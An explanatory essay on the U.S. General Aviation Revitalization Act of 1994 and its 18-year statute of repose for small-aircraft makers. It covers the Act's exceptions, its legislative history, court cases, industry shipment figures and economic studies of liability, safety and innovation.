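# The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 and the effect of liability on innovation

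## What the Act does and why Congress passed it

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 is a U.S. federal law that bars most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft and aircraft parts once the aircraft or part is 18 years old. Congress passed it after manufacturers had argued for most of a decade that lawsuits over old aircraft were destroying their industry. Lawyers and economists have since treated the law as a test of whether liability holds back useful products, and people now cite it in arguments over who should pay when artificial intelligence causes harm.

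General aviation is all civil flying except scheduled airline service. It includes flight training, crop-dusting, medical evacuation, business travel and private flying, and most of the aircraft are small, with a single piston engine. Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Under the older rule of negligence, an injured person had to show that the maker had failed to take reasonable care. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California adopted strict liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Courts across the country followed in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Rhetoric and Reality* (Tarry and Truitt 1995). Almost all the aviation cases were based on claims of defective design, and a design flaw is present in every aircraft of a model for as long as any of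 them fly.

Small aircraft can fly for decades, and manufacturers called their continuing exposure to suits over old aircraft the liability tail. It grew with every sale because earlier aircraft could still crash. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) notes that Cessna, the largest manufacturer, had to defend at least one suit over a 47-year-old airplane. Ed Bolen, a Senate aide who worked on the bill, recalled in *Remembering GARA* (2024), published by the aviation news outlet AIN, that manufacturers were mostly winning but that a suit still cost them an average of $500,000. Cessna stopped making piston aircraft in 1986. Piper entered bankruptcy in 1991, and Bolen recalled that nobody would buy the company because nobody could put a value on its liability tail. Cessna's chairman, Russell Meyer, called the exposure to litigation the "sole reason" his single-engine lines had closed, but other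 observers attributed much of the industry's collapse to other causes.

### How the law works

The Act covers any aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, has certified for fewer than 20 passengers, unless it was flying a scheduled passenger service when the accident happened. This includes helicopters, gliders, balloons and business jets.

The Act is a statute of repose, which sets a time limit that runs from the delivery of a product and can therefore extinguish a claim before anyone is hurt. A statute of limitations, by contrast, runs from the injury or its discovery and penalizes delay in going to court. The Act's limit is 18 years from the day the manufacturer delivers the aircraft to its first buyer or lessee, or to a dealer. The Act bars suits over crashes after that period, but a person injured even a day before it ends can still sue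 afterward, within the time the state's statute of limitations allows.

A new part gets its own time limit, which starts when installation is complete. Lawyers call this the rolling provision. Time on a warehouse shelf does not count, according to *GARA*, an explainer from the pilots' news site AVweb. A used part keeps its existing time limit. Dan Glickman, the bill's chief sponsor in the House, told his colleagues that a used propeller with three years left would still have only three years after being moved to a different airplane.

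State law still governs product liability claims. The Act overrides it only where it would allow a suit after the 18 years have passed, so a state can set a shorter period. The Act also protects a manufacturer only "in its capacity as a manufacturer." It does not protect a company from claims over a faulty repair, nor does it protect pilots, mechanics, operators or dealers.

Congress wrote four exceptions. A claimant can sue over an aircraft of any age by proving that the manufacturer knowingly misrepresented, concealed or withheld safety information it was required to give the FAA, and that the information is causally related to the harm. Someone aboard to receive treatment for a medical or other emergency can also sue, as can anyone who was not aboard, such as a person on the ground. Finally, courts will enforce a manufacturer's written warranty that lasts longer than 18 years.

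The exceptions for patients and bystanders came out of bargaining. Pilots' organizations backed the bill, in effect agreeing that pilots would give up some of their rights to sue, but patients and people on the ground had agreed to nothing. Rodriguez describes the result as a compromise rather than a statement of principle. That seems right, because ordinary passengers had not agreed to give up their rights either, yet the Act bars their claims along with the pilot's.

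Most of the litigation over the exceptions concerns what the manufacturer told the regulator. The standard is hard to meet, partly because the company usually holds the evidence. AVweb describes the case of a 21-year-old Mitsubishi twin-engine plane that crashed in Wyoming, allegedly after ice built up. The judge first ruled for Mitsubishi because an expert's opinion about the design could not show that anyone had knowingly deceived the FAA. The claim was revived only after two former Mitsubishi managers swore that the company had withheld information about icing. In a California case that Rodriguez describes, Bell Helicopter had asked the FAA to approve a longer maintenance interval for a tail rotor part without disclosing at least five military crashes involving the same part, and the court let the suit proceed.

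Suppose a manufacturer delivers a four-seat airplane in June 1980. In June 1995 a mechanic replaces its fuel pump with a newly made one, and in June 2000 the airplane crashes, killing the pilot and a passenger and injuring a man on the ground. The 18-year limit on claims over the original airplane expired in June 1998. The two families therefore cannot sue its maker over the wing, the original fuel tanks or anything else that dates from 1980, unless they can prove that the maker deceived the FAA or they have a warranty that still covers the airplane. The limit for the new pump runs until June 2013, so they can sue the pump's maker if they allege that the pump caused the crash. Replacing the pump does not reopen claims over the rest of the fuel system. The man on the ground can sue over a defect of any age. If the passenger had been a patient on the way to a hospital, the passenger's family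 could do so too, but the pilot's family still could not. All of them can still sue the mechanic.

### From a broad bill to a short one

Senator Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas, where much of the industry is based, first introduced a liability bill for general aviation in 1986. Her General Aviation Accident Liability Standards Act of 1993, introduced that January, would have tied liability to negligence and to what engineering practice made feasible at the time. It would also have made most defendants pay only their own share of the damages, restricted punitive damages, and set a 20-year statute of repose. Broad bills like this one failed to pass in one Congress after another. According to Bolen, the manufacturers then considered what they really needed and settled on the statute of repose alone. Kassebaum introduced a bill limited to that provision in September 1993.

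Bolen recalls that the stripped-down proposal may have started at 12 years before it went to 15. Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio, a determined opponent of product liability reform, wanted 18. When Kassebaum's side protested that they had already moved three years, he answered, "I'm coming down from infinity." The official record contains almost no explanation of the change, and one House committee report still used 15 years to illustrate the replacement rule. The figure of 18 came from negotiation, and nobody seems to have derived it from data on when defects show up.

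The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 8 in March 1994. In the House, trial lawyers and consumer advocates opposed it, and Jack Brooks, the Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, would not let it out of committee. Glickman, a Democrat on the same committee, began collecting signatures on a discharge petition, which lets a majority of the House take a bill away from a committee. He told AIN that he went to Brooks when he had 216 of the 218 names he needed. Brooks relented. The machinists' union, which wanted the factory jobs back, had made it easier for Democrats to break with the trial lawyers. President Clinton signed the Act on August 17, 1994.

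### Eighteen years as proof of a sound design

The supporters' main argument of principle was that 18 years of flying shows an aircraft was soundly designed and built, so a later crash probably has some other cause, such as bad maintenance or pilot error. Federal regulation strengthened this argument, because the FAA approves each design and the process for building it, and mechanics must inspect every aircraft at least once a year. Rodriguez calculates that a typical aircraft will have gone through 18 annual inspections and one to three engine overhauls before the manufacturer is safe from suit. The House Judiciary Committee concluded that any defect regulators had missed should "in most instances" have become apparent by then.

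The V-tail Bonanza complicates this argument. Beech Aircraft introduced the airplane in 1947, with two angled tail surfaces in place of the usual three, and sold more than 10,000 of them. In the early 1950s Beech extended the front edges of the tail surfaces but did not move the internal spar that held them to the fuselage, so the front fifteen inches had no direct support. According to Tarry and Truitt, an investigator for the Civil Aeronautics agency, the FAA's predecessor, recommended in May 1956 that Beech redesign the tail and move the spar forward. Another official raised the same problem in 1958. Bonanza owners had by then hired engineers to design a structural fix, and the FAA suggested that Beech look into it, but Beech declined. A 1958 internal company study found that a conventional tail would add about $1,047 to the cost of each airplane.

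More than 250 V-tail Bonanzas broke up in flight, killing over 500 people. The conventional-tail Bonanza, otherwise identical, broke up at less than one-twentieth the rate. Beech blamed pilots for flying too fast and won every suit until the family of Joseph Beyer, a professional pilot, sued in Alabama. Witnesses had seen Beyer's airplane break apart in 1979. The first jury deadlocked nine to three in the family's favor, and the second took two hours to find the tail defective. Beech corrected the tail only after that verdict and another prominent crash, more than 25 years after the first official warnings. Tarry and Truitt draw much of this history from an article in *Trial*, the trial lawyers' magazine, so it leans toward the plaintiffs, but the government memoranda and the company study are evidence in their own right.

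Beyer's airplane dated from 1956 and was about 23 years old when it crashed. Under the Act, his family's claim over the tail would have expired around 1974. The exception for deceiving the regulator might not have saved the claim, because the regulator's own investigators were warning about the problem. The family would have needed to show that Beech withheld other information it was required to disclose, perhaps the 1958 study.

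The defect appeared well within 18 years, as the durability argument predicts, but that did not get it fixed. The record of a single airplane is also weak evidence about a rare failure. V-tails broke up at an average of about seven a year in a fleet of roughly 10,000, so about 99 in 100 would have flown for 18 years without breaking up, despite having the flaw. Only the record of the whole fleet could reveal the problem, and by 1958 people at Beech and in the government were already looking at that record. The Act would still have allowed suits over newer V-tails, so Beech would have faced some pressure from the courts.

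### Manuals, spare parts and helicopters

Old aircraft often contain newer parts, so the Act's effect depends heavily on what counts as a part. The Ninth Circuit, the first federal appeals court to interpret the Act, considered that question in *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter Corporation* (2000). In January 1997 a sightseeing helicopter on Saipan ran out of usable fuel ten minutes from its destination and crashed, killing pilot Brian Caldwell and a passenger. Caldwell had not known that the engine could not burn the last two gallons in the tanks. Enstrom had sold the helicopter in 1974, so the time limit for claims over the tanks themselves had passed years earlier. The plaintiffs instead based their claim on the flight manual, which did not warn about the two gallons and which Enstrom had revised several times within the previous 18 years.

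The judges agreed that a flight manual is part of the aircraft rather than a separate product, because federal rules require the manufacturer to supply one with each helicopter and to include the information a pilot needs to fly it safely. A new typeface or a change to an unrelated page does not restart the Act's time limit for lawsuits. The limit restarts only if the manufacturer substantively altered or deleted the relevant warning and the plaintiffs allege that this caused the crash.

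Lawyers for manufacturers disliked the ruling. The law firm Reed Smith warned that companies would stop adding new safety information to their manuals if every revision exposed them to another 18 years of suits. AVweb pointed out that a company that keeps quiet about a known danger also risks being accused of concealing it from the FAA. The worry is partly justified, but the critics overstated it. A clear and accurate new warning gives a plaintiff little to sue over, and the Act still protects omissions that date from the original manual. The Supreme Court of Texas applied that limit in *In re Bell Helicopter Services Inc.* in April 2026. Bell had revised its manual repeatedly but had never changed the disputed checklist line about securing the engine cowling, so the court ordered judgment for Bell.

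Three days earlier, in *McAuliffe v. Robinson Helicopter Co* (2026), the Ninth Circuit had ruled in the plaintiffs' favor on spare parts. The case concerned a helicopter delivered on December 8, 2000. Its rotor hub and blades were replaced with identical Robinson parts on December 14, 2018, six days after the original 18 years had run out, and it broke up over Hawaii the following April. The family's experts argued that the rotor design had always been too light. Two of the three judges held that a new part restarts its own clock even if it is an exact copy of the old one, because the Act requires only that a new part replace another. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented. She read *Caldwell* as requiring a material change, so an identical hub would not restart the clock, just as an identical manual would not. If the majority's reading stands, a company that keeps selling the same spare part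 remains exposed to liability for that part's design indefinitely, at least in the western states the court covers. Robinson obtained an extension until October 13, 2026, to ask the U.S. Supreme Court for review.

All three of these disputes involved helicopters, and Kovarik (2008) objects in *A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* to how many kinds of aircraft the Act covers. Congress acted because the market for piston airplanes had failed, while American business jets sold well throughout. Yet the Act's final wording protects the makers of nearly all aircraft with fewer than 20 seats, including jets and helicopters, and Kovarik finds that the hearings never considered a law that broad. On this view, people are losing valid claims even though no legislator decided that they should. Kovarik wants Congress to amend the Act and keep what works in it.

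The objection is stronger as a criticism of how Congress deliberated than of how the Act was drafted. Kassebaum's January 1993 bill already defined general aviation aircraft by the same limit of 20 seats and the same exclusion of scheduled flights, so any member could have seen how broad the definition was a year and a half before the final vote. The definition originally covered only "powered" aircraft, and the Act dropped that word.

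## Industry records: did lawsuits cause the collapse, and did the Act reverse it?

American factories shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994, the year Congress passed the Act. By 2000 shipments had tripled to 2,816. These figures come from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), the industry's trade group, and appear in *General Aviation* (2001) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency. GAMA's *General Aviation Aircraft Shipment Report* (2026) lists 2,316 airplanes made in the United States in 2025, the latest full year. Its total of 3,230 includes airplanes built abroad.

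| Year | US-made aircraft shipped | Share of 1978 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | about 18,000 | 100% |
| 1994 | 928 | 5% |
| 2000 | 2,816 | 16% |
| 2025 | 2,316 | 13% |

The collapse was mainly in piston airplanes, the kind that private owners and flight schools use. American companies built 14,389 single-engine airplanes in 1978, according to a figure Tarry and Truitt quote. In 2025 they built 1,258 single-engine piston airplanes, 32 piston twins, 446 turboprops (propeller airplanes with turbine engines) and 580 business jets.

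Tarry and Truitt found that total billings rose while unit sales fell sharply, because the manufacturers moved into business aircraft. These earned better margins and drew fewer lawsuits, since the professional pilots who fly them crash less often. They also sell for far more. By GAMA's figures for 2025, Gulfstream's 158 jets were worth about $10 billion, while Cirrus, now the largest maker of piston airplanes, billed $1.2 billion for 797 aircraft, 106 of them small jets.

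### What the lawsuits cost

Accounts of the industry's liability costs repeatedly cite the same two figures, about $24 million a year in the late 1970s and later a little over $200 million a year, but they disagree about the dates and what the figures measure. Some call them insurance premiums. *Planes, claims and automobiles* (Works in Progress, 2022) treats them as claims paid in 1977 and 1985. Rodriguez, following a House committee, calls them product liability costs and dates them to 1978 and 1992.

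GAO describes the figures most fully. They come from a study GAMA commissioned in 1986, which added up paid claims and legal defense expenses for the whole industry, including engine and parts makers. They therefore measure the cost of claims, not premiums. GAO dates the figures to 1976 and 1986. A study commissioned in 1986 may not have had full-year data for 1986, which would explain why others say 1985. Consumer prices roughly doubled over the decade, so the real cost rose between fourfold and fivefold.

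In 1987 Beech, Cessna and Piper put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for each aircraft they built that year. GAMA's figure for 1962 was $51 per aircraft.

Tarry and Truitt give the example of an imaginary manufacturer that has 100,000 aircraft in service, builds 200 new ones in a year and pays $20 million for liability insurance. The insurance costs $100,000 per new aircraft, but only $200 per aircraft in service, any of which could crash and lead to a lawsuit.

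The liability cost per new aircraft also rises when sales fall, even if total liability costs stay the same. By the industry's own totals, those costs rose from $24 million to $210 million. If sales had stayed at 18,000 aircraft, that increase would have raised the cost per aircraft from about $1,300 to about $11,700. Most of the remaining rise toward $100,000 came from dividing by far fewer aircraft. The $100,000 figure also cannot be what a typical buyer paid for liability. GAO puts the average price of a new single-engine piston airplane at nearly $112,000 in 1990, which would have left as little as $12,000 for the engine, the airframe and everything else.

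Some critics understated the cost of lawsuits. John Baker, president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, wrote in 1988 that the cost per airplane would be about what it was in the mid-1970s if the industry were selling 20,000 to 25,000 good airplanes a year. At that volume, $210 million would still have come to at least $8,400 per airplane, several times the mid-1970s figure. Lawsuits had become a much bigger expense, though not one of $100,000 per airplane.

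### Why old airplanes might stop a company building new ones

A manufacturer owes damages for a defective 1965 airplane whether or not it builds another one. Rodriguez reports that Cessna spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits during the eight years when it made no piston airplanes. Because stopping production did not end Cessna's liability for airplanes it had already sold, that liability alone is a poor reason to stop. The manufacturers' explanation is incomplete unless it shows how liability for old airplanes affected the decision to build new ones.

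Insurance pricing could make liability for old airplanes raise the cost of building new ones. If insurers based premiums on current sales, each new airplane sold would raise the manufacturer's premium, and that increase would be a real cost of production. But by 1987 Piper had no outside liability insurance, Cessna was covering the first $50 million of its losses each year, and Beech was covering the first $100 million. When a manufacturer pays its own claims, selling a new airplane does not increase what it owes on old ones.

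Bankruptcy risk is a better explanation, at least for Piper. When a company may fail, investors in a new production line could lose part of their returns to people with claims over old aircraft. This problem, which economists call debt overhang, could stop a worthwhile project even if the project added nothing to the old debts. It fits the reluctance of buyers to take on Piper's liabilities. It fits the other two big manufacturers, Beech and Cessna, badly. Opponents of the Act pointed out that the two companies were together making about $100 million a year in profit while Congress debated the Act.

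Lawsuits could also have used up scarce capital. Cessna spent about as much each year defending them as it had budgeted for research and development, $20 million to $25 million. Yet it kept building business jets, so it could evidently fund products it expected to be profitable. Rodriguez replies that jet profits are weak evidence about piston airplanes, whose thin margins made any liability cost harder to absorb. That is a fair reply, but it applies to the liability each new piston airplane adds, not to liability for airplanes already sold.

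The clearest example of liability for old products discouraging a new one comes from Unison Industries, which made magnetos, the traditional ignition system for piston engines. Before 1985 Unison was developing an electronic ignition that would have improved engine performance and cut maintenance costs, but it decided not to sell the system. A Unison executive later told Congress that the new system "would draw into question the soundness of" the company's existing products. A better design could become evidence against every magneto already in use, so selling it would have increased the company's liability for old products. After the Act passed, Unison spent $3 million on development and $400,000 on equipment to bring electronic ignition to market, and said it would not have done so without the Act.

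This testimony comes from one company with an interest in the law, but the mechanism makes sense, and the Act weakens it by ending claims over the oldest parts. Unison also said it feared becoming a "technological pioneer" whose decisions a plaintiff's lawyer could second-guess. The Act does much less to ease that fear, because a new product remains open to lawsuits for 18 years.

The Act also shortens the period in which a manufacturer can be sued over each new airplane. A rough calculation suggests how much this is worth. Dividing $210 million by the roughly 200,000 airplanes in the fleet in the mid-1980s gives about $1,050 per airplane per year. Suppose a new airplane flies for 30 years and costs its manufacturer that amount every year. At a 10 percent interest rate, these costs are worth about $9,900 on the day of sale, and the first 18 years account for about $8,600 of that. The Act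 would then save the manufacturer about $1,300, or roughly 1 percent of the price of an average single-engine airplane in 1990.

The saving depends heavily on how fast the manufacturer expects liability costs to grow. If it expects them to grow by 10 percent a year, the growth cancels out the interest, and the Act removes 12 of 30 equally expensive years, saving about $12,600. Claims costs had grown by more than 20 percent a year in the decade before 1986, so a cautious manufacturer had some reason to worry about costs in the distant years. The case for a large direct effect depends more on the fear that costs would keep growing rapidly than on the actual liability costs of old airplanes.

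### Fuel prices, interest rates and too many airplanes

The industry had been through busts before lawsuits were a serious problem. Shipments fell from 35,000 aircraft in 1946 to under 3,000 in 1952, after a boom that the government had encouraged by paying for veterans' flight training. They fell again from nearly 16,000 in 1966 to under 8,000 in 1970.

According to Tarry and Truitt, the boom of the late 1970s also had weak foundations. Veterans rushed to take flying lessons because they expected to lose their training benefits, and flight schools ordered airplanes to meet the demand. High inflation encouraged dealers to buy airplanes, hoping to resell them at a profit. Then fuel prices soared in 1979, the prime lending rate reached about 19 percent in 1981, and the economy shrank in 1982. Manufacturers sustained some sales by offering cheap loans and low down payments, which reduced their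 profits.

The timing favors this explanation for the first part of the slump. Shipments dropped sharply from 1980, but Works in Progress notes that the price of liability insurance did not jump until several years later. A Justice Department working group found that from the late 1970s into the early 1980s such insurance was "readily available at declining cost." Claims were already growing, and in 1982 insurers paid out more than 20 times what they collected in premiums for bodily injury in aircraft accidents. For a while, though, the losses fell on insurers rather than manufacturers.

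Sales of other expensive, fuel-hungry leisure products fell at the same time. Consumer spending on private boats dropped by 66 percent between 1979 and 1982, and shipments of recreational vehicles dropped by 75 percent between 1978 and 1980. These declines make it hard to blame lawsuits for the first few years of the aircraft slump. The comparison is less useful for later years, because spending on boats had recovered by 1985, before falling again, while shipments of recreational vehicles did not return to their earlier level until 2016. J. Storrs Hall, whose book *Where Is My Flying Car?* blames lawsuits for the collapse, argues that the aircraft industry had always recovered before, so something more lasting must have changed.

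Liability is one possible cause of the collapse, because the worst of the insurance crisis came in the mid-1980s and Cessna closed its piston lines in 1986. But the boom had also left thousands of nearly new airplanes that could fly for another 30 years, and manufacturers were offering few improvements to persuade people to buy new ones instead. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 then abolished the investment tax credit. Tax changes effectively raised the price of a new airplane by about 10 percent, according to Works in Progress. One pilot recalled that tax benefits had once made a new airplane no more expensive than a good used one, and that without them he bought used. The loss of the credit came too late to start the slump, but it could have helped prolong it.

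People were also flying less. The number of student pilots fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 96,000 in 1994, and total flying hours fell by 22 percent between 1985 and 1994, according to GAO. If lawsuits had only made new airplanes expensive, people could have kept learning and flying in old ones. Higher fuel and maintenance costs and competition from other pastimes explain this part of the decline better.

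Shipments also did not recover when the liability crisis eased. Product liability insurance rates across the economy peaked in the late 1980s, after nearly every state had passed some kind of liability reform, yet aircraft shipments were still at their low point in 1994. Tarry and Truitt conclude that lawsuits were neither the only cause of the decline nor the most important one, but made it deeper and perhaps longer. That is the most convincing reading of the evidence. Lawsuits hit an industry that had already lost most of its customers, and they gave manufacturers another reason to drop their least profitable products.

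### What happened after 1994

Cessna had promised to resume piston production if Congress changed the law, and in December 1994 it announced a new factory, which opened in Independence, Kansas, in July 1996. By 2001 it had shipped 3,000 airplanes from the reopened lines. Only some of the old models came back. The 311 piston airplanes Cessna sold in 2025 were all versions of the 172, 182 and 206, and it has never revived the two-seat 152 trainer. Piper came out of bankruptcy in 1995 and, according to Rodriguez, grew from 43 employees to almost 1,400.

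Cessna's return is the best evidence that the Act had an effect, but the company had other reasons to return. State and local governments gave it free land, property tax relief, $20 million in cash and subsidized worker training. Tarry and Truitt also suspect that Cessna agreed to create jobs in exchange for the law. A company that has publicly promised to reopen a factory has reasons to do so even if the savings from the law are modest.

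GAMA reported in 1999 that the industry had added more than 25,000 manufacturing jobs in five years. Cessna's new factory employed about 1,000 people by then, so Cessna and Piper together accounted for less than a tenth of those jobs. Many of the others were probably at companies making business jets and their parts, which were also booming. Fractional ownership, in which several customers buy shares in one aircraft, was spreading quickly, and the economy was strong.

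GAO asked six experts to rank the causes of the recovery in manufacturing, and they put the Act first, ahead of fractional ownership and economic growth. Three of the six came from aviation associations, including GAMA and the pilots' group that had lobbied for the Act, so their judgment is informed but not independent.

Between 1994 and 2000, piston airplane shipments nearly quadrupled while total shipments tripled, so piston shipments grew faster than those of jets and turboprops. This would be expected if the Act helped, because most of the lawsuits had involved piston airplanes. But piston shipments had also fallen furthest, and much of their growth came from Cessna's return to the piston market.

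Prices rose after the Act, though its supporters had hoped they would fall. The average new piston airplane cost $162,000 in 1994 and $220,000 in 1999, an increase of 25 percent after inflation. Manufacturers said they were selling more advanced airplanes, and a comparison of similar models partly supports this. Cessna's general counsel said that a 1997 Cessna 172 cost $3,000 less, after inflation, than a 1986 one. That saving is still much smaller than the $70,000 or more that lawsuits had supposedly added to the price of each airplane.

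Manufacturers did face fewer lawsuits after the Act. In 1997 the same Cessna lawyer estimated that the company was receiving less than half as many new suits a year as in the five years before the Act. A common but less reliable comparison comes from one large manufacturer, which told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80 in 2001. That period includes more than a decade before the Act, and accidents were becoming less common throughout. Lawsuits were also declining in other fields, and the number of tort suits per person nationwide fell by 80 percent between 1993 and 2015.

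Some of the cost moved to other businesses. Manufacturers' insurance premiums stabilized after the Act, but Rodriguez reports that premiums for repair shops and for airport businesses that rent out airplanes and teach flying tripled in some cases, as plaintiffs' lawyers looked for defendants the Act did not protect. Makers of recently installed parts could also still be sued. Rodriguez argues that mechanics and operators may be the right people to sue, because maintenance mistakes cause far more crashes than design defects do. That is true overall, but a repair shop can also end up paying for a defect because the Act bars a suit against the manufacturer responsible. The manufacturers' savings therefore overstate what the industry as a whole saved, though nobody seems to have added up the costs that moved.

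Comparing one industry before and after the Act can still rule out the strongest claims on each side. Trial lawyers and consumer advocates had predicted that the Act would not revive production, but production revived. If lawsuits had been the "sole reason" for the closures, as Cessna's chairman said, removing many of them should have brought back much more than a sixth of the old output. The comparison cannot show how many of the extra 1,900 aircraft shipped in 2000 would have been built anyway. Estimating that would require data from a similar industry that went through the same economic boom without a change in the law. Tarry and Truitt warned in 1995 that any recovery would be hard to separate from the subsidies and economic changes around it.

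### The new manufacturers

Supporters also credit the Act with attracting new companies, above all Cirrus and Columbia, which brought modern composite airplanes to market in the late 1990s. But a new company has no airplanes old enough for the Act to cover. An airplane that Cirrus delivered in 1999 did not pass the 18-year mark until 2017, so the Act barred almost no claims against the company for most of its first two decades in business.

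If anything, the liability tail should have given newcomers an advantage before 1994. Cessna and Piper had to pay for lawsuits over decades of old airplanes, so a new company could have undercut them. Yet few new companies started factory production in the 1980s. The market for kit airplanes, which customers assemble themselves, did grow, and kits accounted for more new single-engine registrations than traditional factories did between 1989 and 1992. Kits were cheap, and their makers were harder to sue because the customer had done the building. This suggests that companies stayed out of factory production because they feared lawsuits over new airplanes or doubted that enough people would buy them, and the Act did little about either problem.

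The Act may have helped newcomers indirectly. Investors could see that a successful company's liability would eventually have a limit, and suppliers such as Unison became more willing to sell new equipment for small airplanes. But also in 1994, NASA and the FAA set up a research consortium with manufacturers and universities to develop new technology for light aircraft, and the newcomers entered the market during a long economic expansion. Cirrus, which now leads the market, had no liability for old airplanes that the Act could remove. In 2025 it sold 691 piston airplanes, more than twice as many as Cessna.

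## Statistical studies of liability, safety and innovation

In theory, liability can encourage or discourage new products. A manufacturer that pays for the injuries its products cause has a reason to research safer designs. But if the expected payments are large enough, it is cheaper to stop selling the product, and companies do little research on products they plan to drop.

Suppose a product earns its manufacturer $100 million a year before liability costs, and a safer design would cost $30 million a year and halve those costs. If liability costs are $40 million a year, the safer design saves only $20 million, so the company keeps the old one. If they are $80 million, the safer design saves $40 million, so the company adopts it. If they are $160 million, the company loses money with either design and leaves the market. Research on the safer design pays off only when liability costs fall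 between $60 million and $140 million a year.

Some companies have left a market even though they were winning in court. The economist W. Kip Viscusi gives the example of G. D. Searle, which spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over its Copper-7 contraceptive device. Annual sales were only $11 million, and Searle discontinued the product.

Courts may also be harder on new products than on old ones. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes an experiment in which judges preferred products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. The paper adds that a plaintiff's lawyer can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective, which is what Unison feared about its electronic ignition.

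### Liability costs and research spending

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared the liability costs of large U.S. manufacturers in the early 1980s with their research and development spending relative to sales. This relative spending rose with liability costs when those costs were low to moderate, but fell when they were very high. For a company with average liability costs, they estimated that liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on production methods, as expected if companies were responding to claims of defective design.

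These figures compare companies and do not show what happened when liability changed. In an earlier study, Viscusi and Moore found that industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs relative to sales. Inventive companies may therefore attract more lawsuits, which would make liability appear to encourage research even if it had no effect. Viscusi acknowledges in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that cause and effect are hard to sort out. The data also end in 1984, before the worst of the insurance crisis. Aircraft manufacturers, whose claims costs rose almost ninefold in a decade, may well have reached the range where liability discourages research, but this is a guess.

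Changes in state law provide a better test of cause and effect. Galasso and Luo summarize their 2017 study, in which they found that patenting of medical devices fell when states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less reason to buy devices that reduce the risk of injury, so companies have less reason to invent them.

### Accident rates under strict liability

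Supporters of strict liability expect it to make products safer. Two chapters in *The Liability Maze*, a 1991 book on liability, safety and innovation, examined whether it had made general aviation safer. Tarry and Truitt describe both. In one, Robert Martin compared fatal accident rates in 1950–1969 with those in 1970–1989 and found that they had fallen significantly faster in the earlier period. He called strict liability "a dismal failure" and blamed it for the slowdown.

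Tarry and Truitt were unconvinced, because safety improves quickly in a young industry and more slowly once engineers have fixed the easiest problems. General aviation was mature by the mid-1970s, and each further improvement was likely to cost more than the last. Martin's dividing line also doesn't match the legal change well, because courts began adopting strict liability in 1963, well before the better period ended.

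Andrew Craig found that the fatality rate stayed roughly the same from 1962 to 1986. The number of lawsuits a year was also nearly constant, which suggests that the manufacturers' rising costs came mainly from more expensive cases. A flat fatality rate could mean that liability did not improve safety, or that it kept safety from getting worse as the industry declined. Craig concluded that regulators, manufacturers and courts affected one another in too many ways for anyone to measure the effect of liability easily.

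Nelson and Drews argue in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (2008) that liability made flying more dangerous by making new aircraft expensive. In their account, rising liability costs cut sales of new aircraft by 90 percent, so pilots kept flying old ones. They estimate that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to fly homebuilt airplanes, which crash more often. Their estimate of the effect of aging may be sound, but if much of the drop in sales had other causes, liability accounts for only part of the extra accidents.

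### What owners did when they could no longer sue

The Act made a more careful test possible. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used it to study moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost of an accident. Owners who can collect damages from a manufacturer bear less of the cost of a crash themselves. In the economists' model, an owner keeps adding precautions until the cost of the next one exceeds

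(1 − s) × L × p,

where L is the loss from an accident, p is how much the precaution reduces the chance of one, and s is the share of the loss that the manufacturer pays. Suppose an accident would cost $1 million and a precaution reduces its probability by 1 in 10,000. If the manufacturer would pay half the loss, the precaution is worth $50 to the owner. If the manufacturer would pay nothing, it is worth $100.

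Moral hazard is usually hard to measure because a change in liability also affects manufacturers. They may take less care while their customers take more, and accident figures show only the combined result. The Act avoids this problem because it ended liability for aircraft that manufacturers had designed and built at least 18 years earlier. If two airplanes of the same model are 17 and 19 years old, only the younger one's owner can sue over the design they share. If nothing else changes abruptly at 18 years, a sudden drop in accidents at that age must come from changes in how owners and pilots behave.

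According to their 2008 draft, Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 aircraft from the FAA's registry, excluding helicopters, and used federal records to track their accidents from 1982 to 2003. Because accidents are rare, they chose the sample so that half the aircraft had been in at least one, then weighted the results to match the whole fleet. They also adjusted for each aircraft's model, age, year of manufacture, use and type of owner.

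Helland and Tabarrok's first comparison used the moment the Act took effect, when aircraft at least 18 years old, about 70 percent of the fleet, lost liability coverage at once. Their annual accident risk fell by about 11 percent relative to that of younger aircraft, from a base of 0.74 percent. The second comparison followed aircraft that turned 18 after 1994, and their accident risk fell by almost 12 percent. The published estimate is 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, on the blog Marginal Revolution.

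Two further checks gave mixed support. When the economists repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no drop in accidents, which suggests that turning 18 does not by itself make an aircraft safer. The most direct test, which compared only aircraft aged 17 and 19, showed a drop of about 15 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

The study measures accidents per aircraft, not per hour of flying, so flying an airplane less lowers its measured accident rate. Helland and Tabarrok attribute much of the improvement to modest changes in how much people flew and how they flew. The share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5 percent, while the evidence for a drop in average flying hours was weak. Night flying fell by 67 percent, a drop so large that it is hard to attribute to the Act alone. The flying figures came from surveys that grouped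 aircraft by model rather than age and covered only two years after the Act.

To study precautions, the economists examined accidents that investigators had blamed on weather alone, reasoning that these happen to careful and careless pilots alike. In these accidents, people flying aircraft no longer covered by manufacturer liability were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the aircraft inspected within the past year. The increase across all recorded precautions was about 10 percent, compared with only about 1 percent in the full set of accidents.

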